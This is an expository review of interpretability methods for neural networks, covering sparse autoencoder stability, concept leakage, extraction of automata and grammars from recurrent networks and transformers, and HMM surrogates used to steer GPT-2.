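Sparse autoencoders often fail the test of stability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features to maximise overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back. Only 42% of features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in no other.

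Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other run had no similar feature. A convincing name is therefore poor evidence that a second run would find the same concept. Older autoencoders, with ReLU units and a penalty on total activation, were more stable across runs than TopK autoencoders.

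Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which they trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. A feature had a counterpart in another run about 75% of the time on average, though they compared only the directions the decoder uses to reconstruct activations. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly tracked surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to differ in how they divide that region into features. For a surrogate, this suggests training several autoencoders and keeping only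 the features that recur.

A larger dictionary can also cause problems, because a broad feature may split into several narrow ones, or a narrow feature may absorb part of a broad one. For example, a feature for "starts with L" may fail to activate on "lion" because a separate feature for "lion" activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested how well autoencoders for Google's Gemma models recognise first letters. None matched a simple linear classifier trained on the same activations, and tuning the autoencoders reduced absorption without removing it. The usual test for splitting, described in *Tree SAE* (2026), adds another feature to the best one for a letter and counts a split if the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, rises by more than 0.03. If a surrogate uses an absorbed feature, its rule has exceptions that can't be seen from the feature's name.

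Splitting may be temporary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and came back in the largest dictionaries, alongside the narrow ones. Peng and colleagues stress that these results depend on having the right number of active features.

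### Concepts that carry extra information

A variable can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed all fours and fives from the data and trained a small network to output the probabilities of two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Neither concept applied to any remaining digit, so their true values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two probabilities did so with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The probability that the first network assigns to "is a four" depends on how closely a digit resembles a four, and the second network used these differences.

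The concept network had not been trained to distinguish odd from even digits, so leakage doesn't require training the concepts and the final answer together, but joint training can make it worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had variables for only two. Two concepts weren't enough to solve the task reliably, yet the model solved it almost perfectly because its two variables had also picked up information about the third.

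*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory to explain the problem. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it contains no other information. Training for concept accuracy encourages only sufficiency. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates the consequence with a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its variable for "young".

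Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage about the answer y as

CTL = max( 0, [ I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ] / H(y) )

where ĉ is the learned variable and c the true concept. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. A companion score compares pairs of concepts in the same way. Accuracy can miss the problem completely. On synthetic pictures of 3D shapes, two models each scored 1.000 for both concepts and answers. When Parisini and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, one model performed as well as it should and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Its final step had learned to read something other than the concepts.

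Leakage accounts for much of the gap in the bird benchmark. Saralajew and colleagues found that a linear classifier named the species from a network's concept scores with 72% accuracy. When they allowed each score to depend only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, accuracy fell to 43%, close to the 37.5% possible with the true attributes. Even then, the scores for wings and tails often relied on the bird's head. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so any clue to a bird's species helped predict all of its attributes.

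Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and their predictions use information that the concept scores don't contain. With separate annotations for each image, one such model named 67.5% of species correctly, but only 52.2% could be identified from its concept scores alone. Blurring the relevant body part hardly changed the concept score, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

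Rounding concept scores to yes or no removes much of the extra information, though Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about the data. A model with a low leakage score can still be unsound. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the architecture with the lowest score, close to zero, predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that confining a model to its concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. That is a good reason to let a surrogate carry unexplained information, but in a variable labelled "unexplained", so that readers don't mistake it for a concept such as wing colour.

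### Wrong concept labels

Another weakness of post-hoc bottlenecks is that their concept labels often come from other datasets or other networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with random projections of a frozen image network's activations. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, a classifier using these meaningless variables was nearly as accurate as one using the same number of named concepts. With enough random projections, the final classifier can recover the original activations regardless of what the variables are called.

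They then used synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes, for which they knew the true concepts. They compared each bottleneck's learned classifier with a fixed classifier that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
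| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, so task accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. The correct rule barely beats random guessing (2.8%) when it is applied to Grounding DINO's labels. The detector often missed concepts that were present, but it could still be right about 85% of them because most concepts are absent from any given image. Random errors did little harm because they average out in training, but systematic errors do not. If a labelling network reports a boat whenever it detects water, the variable called "boat" will track water. Checking a few hundred labels by hand and looking for patterns in the mistakes is therefore more useful than reporting the accuracy of the whole model.

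### What identifiability theory permits

A set of concepts is identifiable if, with enough data, every successful run finds the same set, apart from the order and sign of the features. Peng and colleagues prove such a result under strong assumptions. Every activation vector must be an exact sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M. The directions must be distinct enough for the active ones to be recoverable, and the data must contain a wide variety of examples of every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K features, and a dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K features for some input. They also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary that is too small recovers the most common features first.

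Other results depend heavily on assumptions about the features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two runs can learn the same directions but differ in which features are active. They obtain near-identifiability when features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions and no two features always occur together. The result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also requires sparse features with nearly perpendicular directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature.

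These theorems concern directions and activations, so they can justify the claim that a second run would find the same variable, but not that the variable's name is right. They also cannot separate concepts that always occur together. In the toy network, all the singular sentences are about a cat and all the plural ones are about dogs, so variables called `singular` and `about_a_cat` have the same value in every sentence. Both fit the four probabilities perfectly and take about the same length to state. To find out which one the network uses, somebody has to give it the subject "cats" and see which verb it gives the higher probability.

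## Extracting a probabilistic automaton by querying the network

A single query returns the toy network's verb probabilities for the subject "dogs". An algorithm can use thousands of queries to build an automaton without examining the network's weights. Nobody has to choose the concepts in advance, because each state is a group of prefixes (beginnings of strings) that the network continues in nearly the same way.

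### Building the table

Most such algorithms descend from L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for automata that only accept or reject strings. L* uses membership queries, which return whether the target accepts a given string, and equivalence queries, which compare a proposed automaton with the target. If the two differ, the equivalence query returns a counterexample, a string that only one of them accepts. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018) applied L* to recurrent networks that classify strings. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapted L* to recurrent networks that output probabilities.

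Their algorithm fills in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. An entry is the network's probability for the last symbol of the continuation, given everything before it. The algorithm uses these conditional probabilities because the probabilities of long strings are all close to zero and would look alike. At the start, the columns are the single symbols and "stop". For the toy network, the table ends up with four rows:

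| Prefix | cat | dogs | runs | run | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| dogs | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| cat runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm extends each prefix by each symbol and compares the new row with the existing ones. Two rows match if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t. If the new row matches no existing row, the algorithm adds its prefix to the table. It doesn't add "dogs run", because the sentence always stops there, just as it does after "cat runs". Sometimes two prefixes have matching rows, but adding the same symbol to both produces rows that don't match. The algorithm then adds a longer continuation as a new column, which separates the two prefixes.

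Next, the algorithm groups the rows that agree and makes each group a state. A state's probabilities are the average of its rows, weighted by how often the network produces each prefix. To test the automaton, the algorithm samples strings from both the network and the automaton and looks for a prefix after which the two models' next-symbol probabilities differ by more than t. If it finds one, it adds every prefix of that string to the table and repeats the process. If a fixed number of samples yields no counterexample, it accepts the automaton.

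### Choosing the tolerance

The rows for "cat" and "dogs" differ by 0.90, so any tolerance below that keeps them as separate states, and the automaton reproduces the toy network exactly. If the network also treated "bird" as a singular subject, the rows for "bird" and "cat" would match and the two prefixes would share a state. That state would correspond to the concept *singular*, although the automaton would not contain that label.

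A tolerance between 0.90 and 0.95 merges "cat" and "dogs". The merged state gives "runs" a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, so the result is the program with independent draws, which diverges from the network by 0.478 nats. After "dogs", the automaton gives "runs" a probability of 0.59 and the network gives it 0.05. The equivalence test doesn't detect this error because the difference of 0.54 is within the tolerance.

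A tolerance of 0.92 is unrealistically large for four words, but a much smaller one causes the same error in a larger vocabulary. Suppose there are fifty singular and fifty plural verb forms, all equally common within their group. After a singular subject, each singular form has probability 0.019 and each plural form 0.001. The largest difference between the rows for a singular and a plural subject is therefore 0.018, so a tolerance of 0.1 merges them. The differences over all singular forms add up to 0.90, as before, but the algorithm compares only one symbol at a time.

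Weiss and colleagues ran into this problem with a network trained on SPiCe 1, a 20-symbol language from a sequence-prediction competition. With a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm quickly accepted a single-state automaton whose most probable next symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of predictions. When they lowered the tolerance to 0.05 and removed the thresholds that normally make the algorithm ignore rare symbols, the algorithm produced an automaton with 152 states, and the disagreement fell to 9.3%. They suggest starting with a large tolerance and lowering it if the algorithm finishes too quickly.

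Some tolerance is necessary, though. *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact version of L* that merges two prefixes only if the probabilities of all their continuations are proportional. This version is guaranteed to finish only if an exact deterministic automaton exists. The "long" and "short" automaton described earlier has no exact deterministic equivalent, but a tolerance of 0.1 reduces its endless sequence of probabilities for another b to three states, for zero, one, and two or more b's.

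Tolerances also make the grouping partly arbitrary. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.58 agrees with both 0.50 and 0.66, but those two don't agree with each other. The row with 0.58 can join either of the others, so two people who run the method may get different automata. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) avoids this by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and merging rows only if all their entries fall into the same intervals. The grouping is then unique, but rows with 0.599 and 0.601 may end up in different states, even though 0.501 and 0.599 count as equal.

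Carrasco and colleagues also describe a network-like model over a single symbol a, whose probability of continuing is sometimes 0.4 and sometimes 0.6. A one-state automaton with probability 0.5 is always within a tolerance of 0.15. But if the model switches between the two probabilities at ever longer intervals, infinitely many prefixes differ from one another by more than this tolerance, and an algorithm that gives each its own state never finishes.

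### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues tested their method on small two-layer LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, with hidden dimensions of 20 to 100. The method worked very well when the training language came from a small automaton. For networks trained on probabilistic versions of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of tiny test languages, it recovered the original automaton's structure every time, taking about a minute per network. It did the same for three languages that require unlimited memory of the past.

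The table below gives the share of predictions in which each surrogate's most probable next symbol differed from the network's (one minus the match accuracy). The n-gram model predicts the next symbol from counts of what followed the last few symbols in 500,000 samples for the first two languages and millions for the others. The spectral method works from a matrix of string probabilities.

| Training language | Symbols | States from L* | L* | Spectral | n-gram |
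|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-state cycle | 2 | 9 | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| Five-state cycle | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 152 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 962 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 4,999 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 5,000 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

On SPiCe 4 and 6, the algorithm stopped because it reached its limit of 5,000 prefixes, and the n-gram models were far more accurate. An n-gram model is itself a deterministic automaton, with one state for each recent sequence of symbols, so more accurate automata existed, but the search didn't find them within its limit. They were also large (the n-gram table for SPiCe 6 had 127,817 entries), and a person couldn't read a table of that size or an automaton with 5,000 unnamed states.

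### The spectral method

The spectral method uses linear algebra instead of merging rows. It starts from a Hankel matrix, which has a row for each prefix, a column for each continuation, and the probability of the combined string in each entry. The rank of the full matrix, which is the maximum number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes those probabilities. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) uses this to show that exact learning needs no more counterexamples than there are states, since each counterexample raises the rank of the learner's partial matrix by one.

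In the toy example, the part of the matrix with rows "cat" and "dogs" and columns "runs" and "run" is

```
0.57  0.03
0.02  0.38
```

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two. For the program with independent draws, the rows are (0.354, 0.246) and (0.236, 0.164). The second is two thirds of the first, so the rank is one. Leaving out grammatical number therefore lowers the rank by one.

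A trained network's matrix has small irregularities that give it a very high rank. The spectral method uses a singular value decomposition to split the matrix into components ordered by size, keeps the k largest, and derives from them one transition matrix for each symbol. The two components of the toy matrix have sizes of about 0.57 and 0.38, so both are needed. Keeping only the first gives "dogs run" a value of 0.009 instead of 0.38, and the four values add up to only 0.72. Truncation minimises squared error but does not ensure that the result is a probability distribution.

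This is a serious defect in a surrogate. Weiss and colleagues avoided probability-based measures of error in their comparison because the spectral automata might not define probabilities. *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how to turn a weighted automaton with a finite total into an ordinary probabilistic one by rescaling its weights, but the construction requires non-negative weights, which the spectral method doesn't guarantee. Spectral automata are also non-deterministic, so after reading a prefix they are in a weighted mixture of states instead of a single state that a reader could try to name.

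In return, the method can represent hidden random choices compactly. The matrix for the "long" and "short" automaton has rank three, whereas exact L* would add states forever. The spectral method was also the most accurate on SPiCe 0, a language with four symbols. It disagreed with the network in 5.3% of predictions, compared with 8.4% for an L* automaton with 4,988 states.

### Learning from whole-string probabilities

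Some systems return only the probability of a complete string. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* recovers the next-symbol probabilities by storing the string probabilities in a tree and adding them up within each branch. In the toy example, the two sentences that begin with "cat" have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.03. The total for that branch is 0.60, so the probability of "runs" after "cat" is 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. For longer strings, these estimates improve as the tree grows. The algorithm then merges branches if doing so changes no observed string's probability by more than 0.0001.

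The test networks came from a 2023 competition to extract simple models from trained recurrent networks and transformers, which Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe in *TAYSIR Competition*. On ten language models with 7 to 66 symbols, the algorithm produced automata with 10 to 91 states, while the competition winners' automata had 55 to 1,412. Most runs took less than half an hour on a laptop. The smaller automata were less accurate, with mean squared errors of up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, versus at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the winners'.

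Squared error on string probabilities is a lenient measure, so two figures this small don't guarantee a close match. A string of ten symbols, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 0.001. An automaton that assigns it probability zero has a squared error of about 10⁻⁶ on that string, even though its KL divergence from the network is infinite. These results show that small automata can capture the most probable strings, but they provide little evidence about the rest.

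### Transformers

L* needs only queries, so it can be applied to a transformer without modification. Aichernig and coauthors won the TAYSIR competition with a black-box method of this kind for both recurrent networks and transformers. But a transformer, unlike a recurrent network, has no state that it updates symbol by symbol, so there is less reason to expect a small automaton to fit it.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, work with transformers similar to BERT that classify strings from formal languages. These networks produce an internal vector that summarises the string, and the researchers treat it as a state. They model how the vector changes as the string gets longer, then run L* on that model. The resulting automata accept or reject strings and contain no probabilities.

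The table needs a column for every symbol, which is an obstacle for a general language model such as GPT-2, with its alphabet of about 50,000 tokens. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) greatly reduce the problem by allowing only a few chosen words at each step and keeping only the two most probable. In one experiment, they compared how GPT-2 continues "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" when the options are ten fields, such as medicine and engineering. The results varied considerably with whether the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, adds a space before a word. This setting determines whether "medicine" is one token or three, and if it is three, its probability is the product of three token probabilities.

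An automaton of this kind is useful for answering a narrow question about bias, but it describes GPT-2 only under the chosen restrictions. Even the restriction to the two most probable symbols can remove the option to stop. In an example from Carrasco and colleagues, 70% of the probability then goes to strings that never end.

### What the guarantees cover

The automaton that Weiss and colleagues extract is always within the tolerance on every prefix in the table, even if the algorithm stops early. For other strings, the guarantee is "probably approximately correct". Suppose the automaton is wrong about more than a share ε of the strings the network generates. The chance that N independent samples all miss the errors is then less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

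N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

Weiss and colleagues used up to 500 samples. If all 500 are drawn from the network and the automaton passes on every one, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong about at most 0.6% of strings drawn this way. If the algorithm tests several automata in turn, each test must use a smaller δ to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

This guarantee leaves out most of what an auditor cares about. If the network misbehaves on one string in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples include no such string. The automaton also counts as wrong only when it differs from the network by more than the tolerance. With t = 0.1, an automaton in which verbs always agree with their subjects would pass the test on the toy network, although the network makes agreement errors 5% of the time. Small differences also compound. If the network gives each of 20 symbols a probability of 0.6 and the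 automaton gives each 0.5, every prediction is within the tolerance, but the network's probability for the whole string is about 38 times the automaton's.

The distribution of the test strings matters too. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* accepts an automaton if 10,000 randomly generated strings reveal no counterexample. If the symbols are chosen uniformly, most of these strings are nonsense, and the network and almost any automaton both give them probabilities close to zero, so the test is easy to pass.

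The guarantee also does not ensure that the algorithm will finish. On the SPiCe languages, Weiss and colleagues had to stop it every time except when it accepted the one-state automaton, so the results from the stopped runs have only the guarantee for prefixes in the table. Querying is still much more efficient than learning from samples alone. Weiss and colleagues mention a sample-based method that has a formal guarantee but needs about 13 million samples for an automaton with two states and two symbols.

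### Hidden Markov models of large language models

Researchers have distilled automata from larger language models for a different purpose, which is to steer the text they generate. Suppose a sentence has to contain the word "winter". At each step, one needs the probability that the rest of the sentence will contain it, and computing this exactly from the language model would mean adding up an astronomical number of continuations. A hidden Markov model can do the sum quickly. The steering rule multiplies two factors and rescales:

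P(next word | text so far, goal) ∝ P_network(next word | text so far) × P_HMM(goal | text so far, next word)

The language model keeps the text fluent, while the surrogate accounts for the text still to come. GeLaTo (2023) and Ctrl-G (2024) used this approach for logical constraints such as required keywords. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) extended it to properties such as toxicity, using a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word.

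Weng and colleagues sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 large without any prompt, then used expectation-maximisation to fit a model with 4,096 hidden states. This method alternates between estimating which states produced each text and updating the probabilities to match. Sampling took about 18 hours on one graphics card, and fitting took two hours. Without steering, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic for 25.4% of prompts. Steering reduced this share to between 1.6% and 2.6%, depending on the settings, and made generation about 10% slower. On Gemma-2B, a larger model, the share fell from 23% to 2%.

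Successful steering doesn't require a faithful surrogate. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden Markov model fitted to GPT-2 large barely uses the preceding text. When they replaced "coach" with "employee" in "they fired the coach after just one", its next-word probabilities hardly changed, even though words like "season" and "game" are much more plausible with "coach".

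Part of the problem is that the model's current state has to carry all its information about the earlier text. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the information shared between past and future is at most the logarithm of the number of states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states. That is very little for a paragraph, but it can't fully explain the problem, because distinguishing a coach from an employee takes only one bit. The fitted model evidently uses its states for other things.

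To remedy this, they estimate the current state from GPT-2's own activations and use the hidden Markov model only for the continuation. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, fell by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. Since the test texts came from GPT-2, the 60% drop means the KL divergence for the next token fell by about 0.92 nats. Yet the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 1.6% to 1.5%. In a task with required keywords, both versions satisfied the constraint every time. The surrogate can do this even with a poor model of English, because it only has to rule out words after which the constraint can no longer be met.

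These surrogates are tractable but not readable. It is possible to compute a surrogate's exact probability that a given word will appear in the next 20 tokens, which is useful for estimating how likely rare outputs are if the surrogate is accurate enough. But a model with 4,096 states and GPT-2's vocabulary contains about 223 million probabilities, and its states have numbers instead of names. Fitting optimises the states for predicting text, not for matching concepts that people recognise. The version that uses GPT-2's activations is more faithful but even harder to read, because determining its current state requires the original network.

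## Recovering a grammar, and checking it where the true grammar is known

No finite automaton can capture a nested pattern such as aⁿbⁿ, so automaton learning never finishes and the automaton keeps growing. However large the automaton gets, it never contains the short rule a person would state, S → a S b.

To find that rule, an algorithm has to infer which parts of a string belong together, because the string doesn't mark them. If every rule joins two parts, a string of three words has two possible trees, a string of four has five, and a string of ten has 4,862. More than one grammar can also fit the same strings, since the rules S → a T, T → S b and T → b also generate aⁿbⁿ.

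### Rules from a sequence of growing automata

*Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) uses the endless growth of the automata as evidence. For aⁿbⁿ, the first automaton L* proposes might accept only ab, the second also aabb, and the third also aaabbb. Each new automaton extends the previous one in the same way, by inserting an extra a and b in the middle of its path.

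Their algorithm compares consecutive automata and marks the new states. These states form a pattern, a small automaton with one entry and one exit. The algorithm then finds the older pattern that the new one attaches to. The point of attachment divides the older pattern into a left half and a right half, and the resulting rule allows the new pattern to appear between them. In the example, this gives S → a S b, alongside S → a b for the first automaton. Patterns that loop, such as brackets that can stand side by side, get an additional rule that allows any number of copies.

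If the sequence of automata follows such rules exactly, the algorithm provably finds the smallest set of rules that generates it. Real sequences contain errors, so Yellin and Weiss discard every pattern that appears only once. They tested the method on very small two-layer LSTMs with a hidden dimension of 10, each trained on 10,000 strings from a known probabilistic grammar.

| Type of language | Example | Tested | Fully recovered |
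|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern n times, then another n times | aⁿbⁿ | 6 | 4 |
| Nested brackets | four kinds of bracket | 5 | 3 |
| Nested brackets with extra conditions | two kinds that must alternate | 4 | 3 |

For the language with three kinds of bracket, the algorithm missed some rules and added a false one. Three of the four complete failures involved alternatives such as "ab or cd". L* added one alternative first and the other in a later automaton, and the algorithm couldn't combine the two steps into one rule. In the fourth, the extracted automata wrongly required a particular symbol between every pair of brackets, and the resulting rules didn't keep the brackets balanced. Some of the successes were narrow, including one correct grammar that depended on a pattern that appeared only twice, the minimum for the algorithm to keep it.

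The method recovers rules but not their probabilities. L* needs yes-or-no answers, so Yellin and Weiss count a string as accepted if the network assigns a probability above a threshold to each symbol and to the end of the string. One could estimate the rule probabilities afterwards by sampling strings from the network and counting how often each rule occurs in their parse trees. If 1,000 samples of aⁿbⁿ contain 667 uses of S → a S b and 1,000 uses of S → a b, the estimates are 0.4 and 0.6. One probability per rule is adequate only if the network's probabilities don't change with nesting depth.

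"Recovered" in the table means the result matched the grammar behind the training data, not the network. Yellin and Weiss wanted rules that extend to unlimited nesting depth, where a network with fixed precision must eventually fail. They suggest using the grammar to correct the network on deeply nested strings. That is a good reason to extract a grammar, but an auditor who needs to know where the network fails would have to add a depth limit.

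### Strings that the grammar leaves out

If someone specifies in advance which symbols open a bracket and which close one, the nesting doesn't have to be inferred. Every well-nested string then has exactly one tree, and a version of L* can fill its table with trees instead of prefixes. *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) applies this idea to recurrent networks. The resulting grammars cannot describe palindromes such as abba, where the same letter opens a pair in the first half and closes one in the second. Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021) acknowledge this limitation in a comment on the work.

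The original method searches the recurrent network's internal state for counterexamples. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) replaces this search with random sampling, so the method also works on transformers. Da Silva and Yovine recovered the correct two-rule grammar from a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets.

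The grammar was nevertheless a poor description of the network. An auditor who read only its two rules would have concluded that the network checks brackets correctly, but the network accepts many badly nested strings. The method missed this because it records every such string as rejected without querying the network. When da Silva and Yovine did query it, the transformer accepted 33 of 78 badly nested strings. A second version of the algorithm, which learns from these answers, queried 12,001 such strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them, including some with too many opening brackets and others with too many closing ones. The queries are not a random sample, so this 79% acceptance rate doesn't apply to badly nested strings in general.

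### Grammars with neural parameters

Another approach fixes the number of symbols, allows every possible rule among them, and learns the rules' probabilities from text. In a neural probabilistic grammar, each symbol has a vector, and a small network converts the vector into probabilities for that symbol's rules. Training adjusts the vectors and the network to raise the probability of each sentence, which is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible trees. To distil a language model this way, one would train the grammar on text sampled from the model.

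Such grammars often waste most of their symbols. Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, compared the rule probabilities of every pair of symbols and found that many were nearly the same. In one pair, the rules that make up the top 90% of each symbol's probability overlapped by 71%. Calling one symbol a noun phrase and another a verb phrase explains nothing if both expand in the same way.

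Park and Kim identify three causes. The vectors and networks are too small to represent enough different distributions. All parent symbols share the same scale for a given pair of child symbols, so making the pair more probable under one parent also affects the others. Training can also become unstable and push symbols towards a single rule or towards equal probabilities for all rules. To address these problems, they use larger vectors and deeper networks, fix the scale of the child symbols, and change the activation function.

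They scored each grammar by how well its phrase boundaries matched those linguists had marked in English text, using F1, where 100 is perfect. With 90 phrase symbols, the new version scored 70.2, slightly more than the 69.6 of an earlier design with 4,500. Both used trees from other unsupervised parsers as guidance. Without guidance, the new version with 30 phrase symbols scored only 46.2, while the standard design scored 52.3, so preventing collapse isn't enough on its own.

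The scores also ignore the labels of the phrases, so they don't show whether any symbol corresponds to a concept. Even the grammar with 30 phrase symbols is far from readable, because it has another 60 symbols that produce words, and so 30 × 90² = 243,000 possible rules with two children. A person could read it only if nearly all of these rules had negligible probabilities.

### The inside algorithm on three words

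A score of 70 on natural text is hard to interpret because the linguists' trees may not be the ones that best predict the words, so researchers also run a controlled test. They write a grammar, generate text from it, train a transformer on the text, and look for the grammar inside the transformer. They know what to look for because the inside–outside algorithm gives the best possible predictions for such text.

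Consider a grammar for noun phrases in which N stands for a noun or noun phrase and A for an adjective. N expands to A N with probability 0.1, to N N with 0.2, to "dog" with 0.4 and to "owner" with 0.3. A expands to "old" or "new" with probability 0.5 each. The inside probability of a symbol for a stretch of words is the probability that the symbol expands to exactly those words:

I(X, i, j) = Σ P(X → Y Z) · I(Y, i, k) · I(Z, k+1, j)

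The sum covers all rules for X and all places k at which the stretch from word i to word j can be split. For the phrase "old dog owner", the results are:

| Stretch | Symbol | Calculation | Inside probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | A | from the rule | 0.5 |
| dog | N | from the rule | 0.4 |
| owner | N | from the rule | 0.3 |
| old dog | N | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.02 |
| dog owner | N | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.024 |
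| old dog owner | N | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.024 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 | 0.0024 |

The two terms in the last row correspond to the two readings of the phrase. The owner is old in the first reading, and the dog is old in the second. Each term contributes 0.0012, so the two readings are equally probable under this grammar.

The outside pass works from the whole string down to its parts and computes how well each symbol fits its surroundings. Suppose the third word is hidden. The outside probability of N in that position is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.008, and that of A is zero because no rule puts an adjective last. The hidden word is therefore "dog" with probability 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.571 and "owner" with probability 0.429.

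*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) proves that a transformer with 2L − 1 layers, and one attention head per grammar symbol in each layer, can run this algorithm on every sentence of up to L words. With that construction, a 12-layer network such as GPT-2 small could parse sentences of at most six words, so a trained network of that depth that handles longer sentences must either approximate the algorithm or use a method that needs fewer layers.

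Trained networks seem to compute something similar. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) recounts that Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on synthetic grammars, and that these transformers generated almost perfect strings. Some attention heads attended to phrase boundaries and gathered information from smaller phrases to identify the larger ones that contained them.

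### How the computation develops during training

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) followed the process from the start of training. The networks were GPT-2-style transformers, mainly with 6 or 12 layers, that had to predict the last symbol of a sentence from all the others. The grammar had three levels with eight symbols each, and its randomly chosen rules had two or three children. The test sentences used only rules with three children, as about one in 8,000 training sentences does.

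The error fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the height of each plateau. Guessing randomly among eight symbols gives an error of 2.08 nats. On the first plateau, at about 1.21 nats, the network uses the last two visible symbols but doesn't distinguish cases where the missing symbol completes a pair from those where it completes a triple. On the second, it does, which typically leaves two candidates for the last symbol and an error of about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The error drops twice more as the network uses more of the tree.

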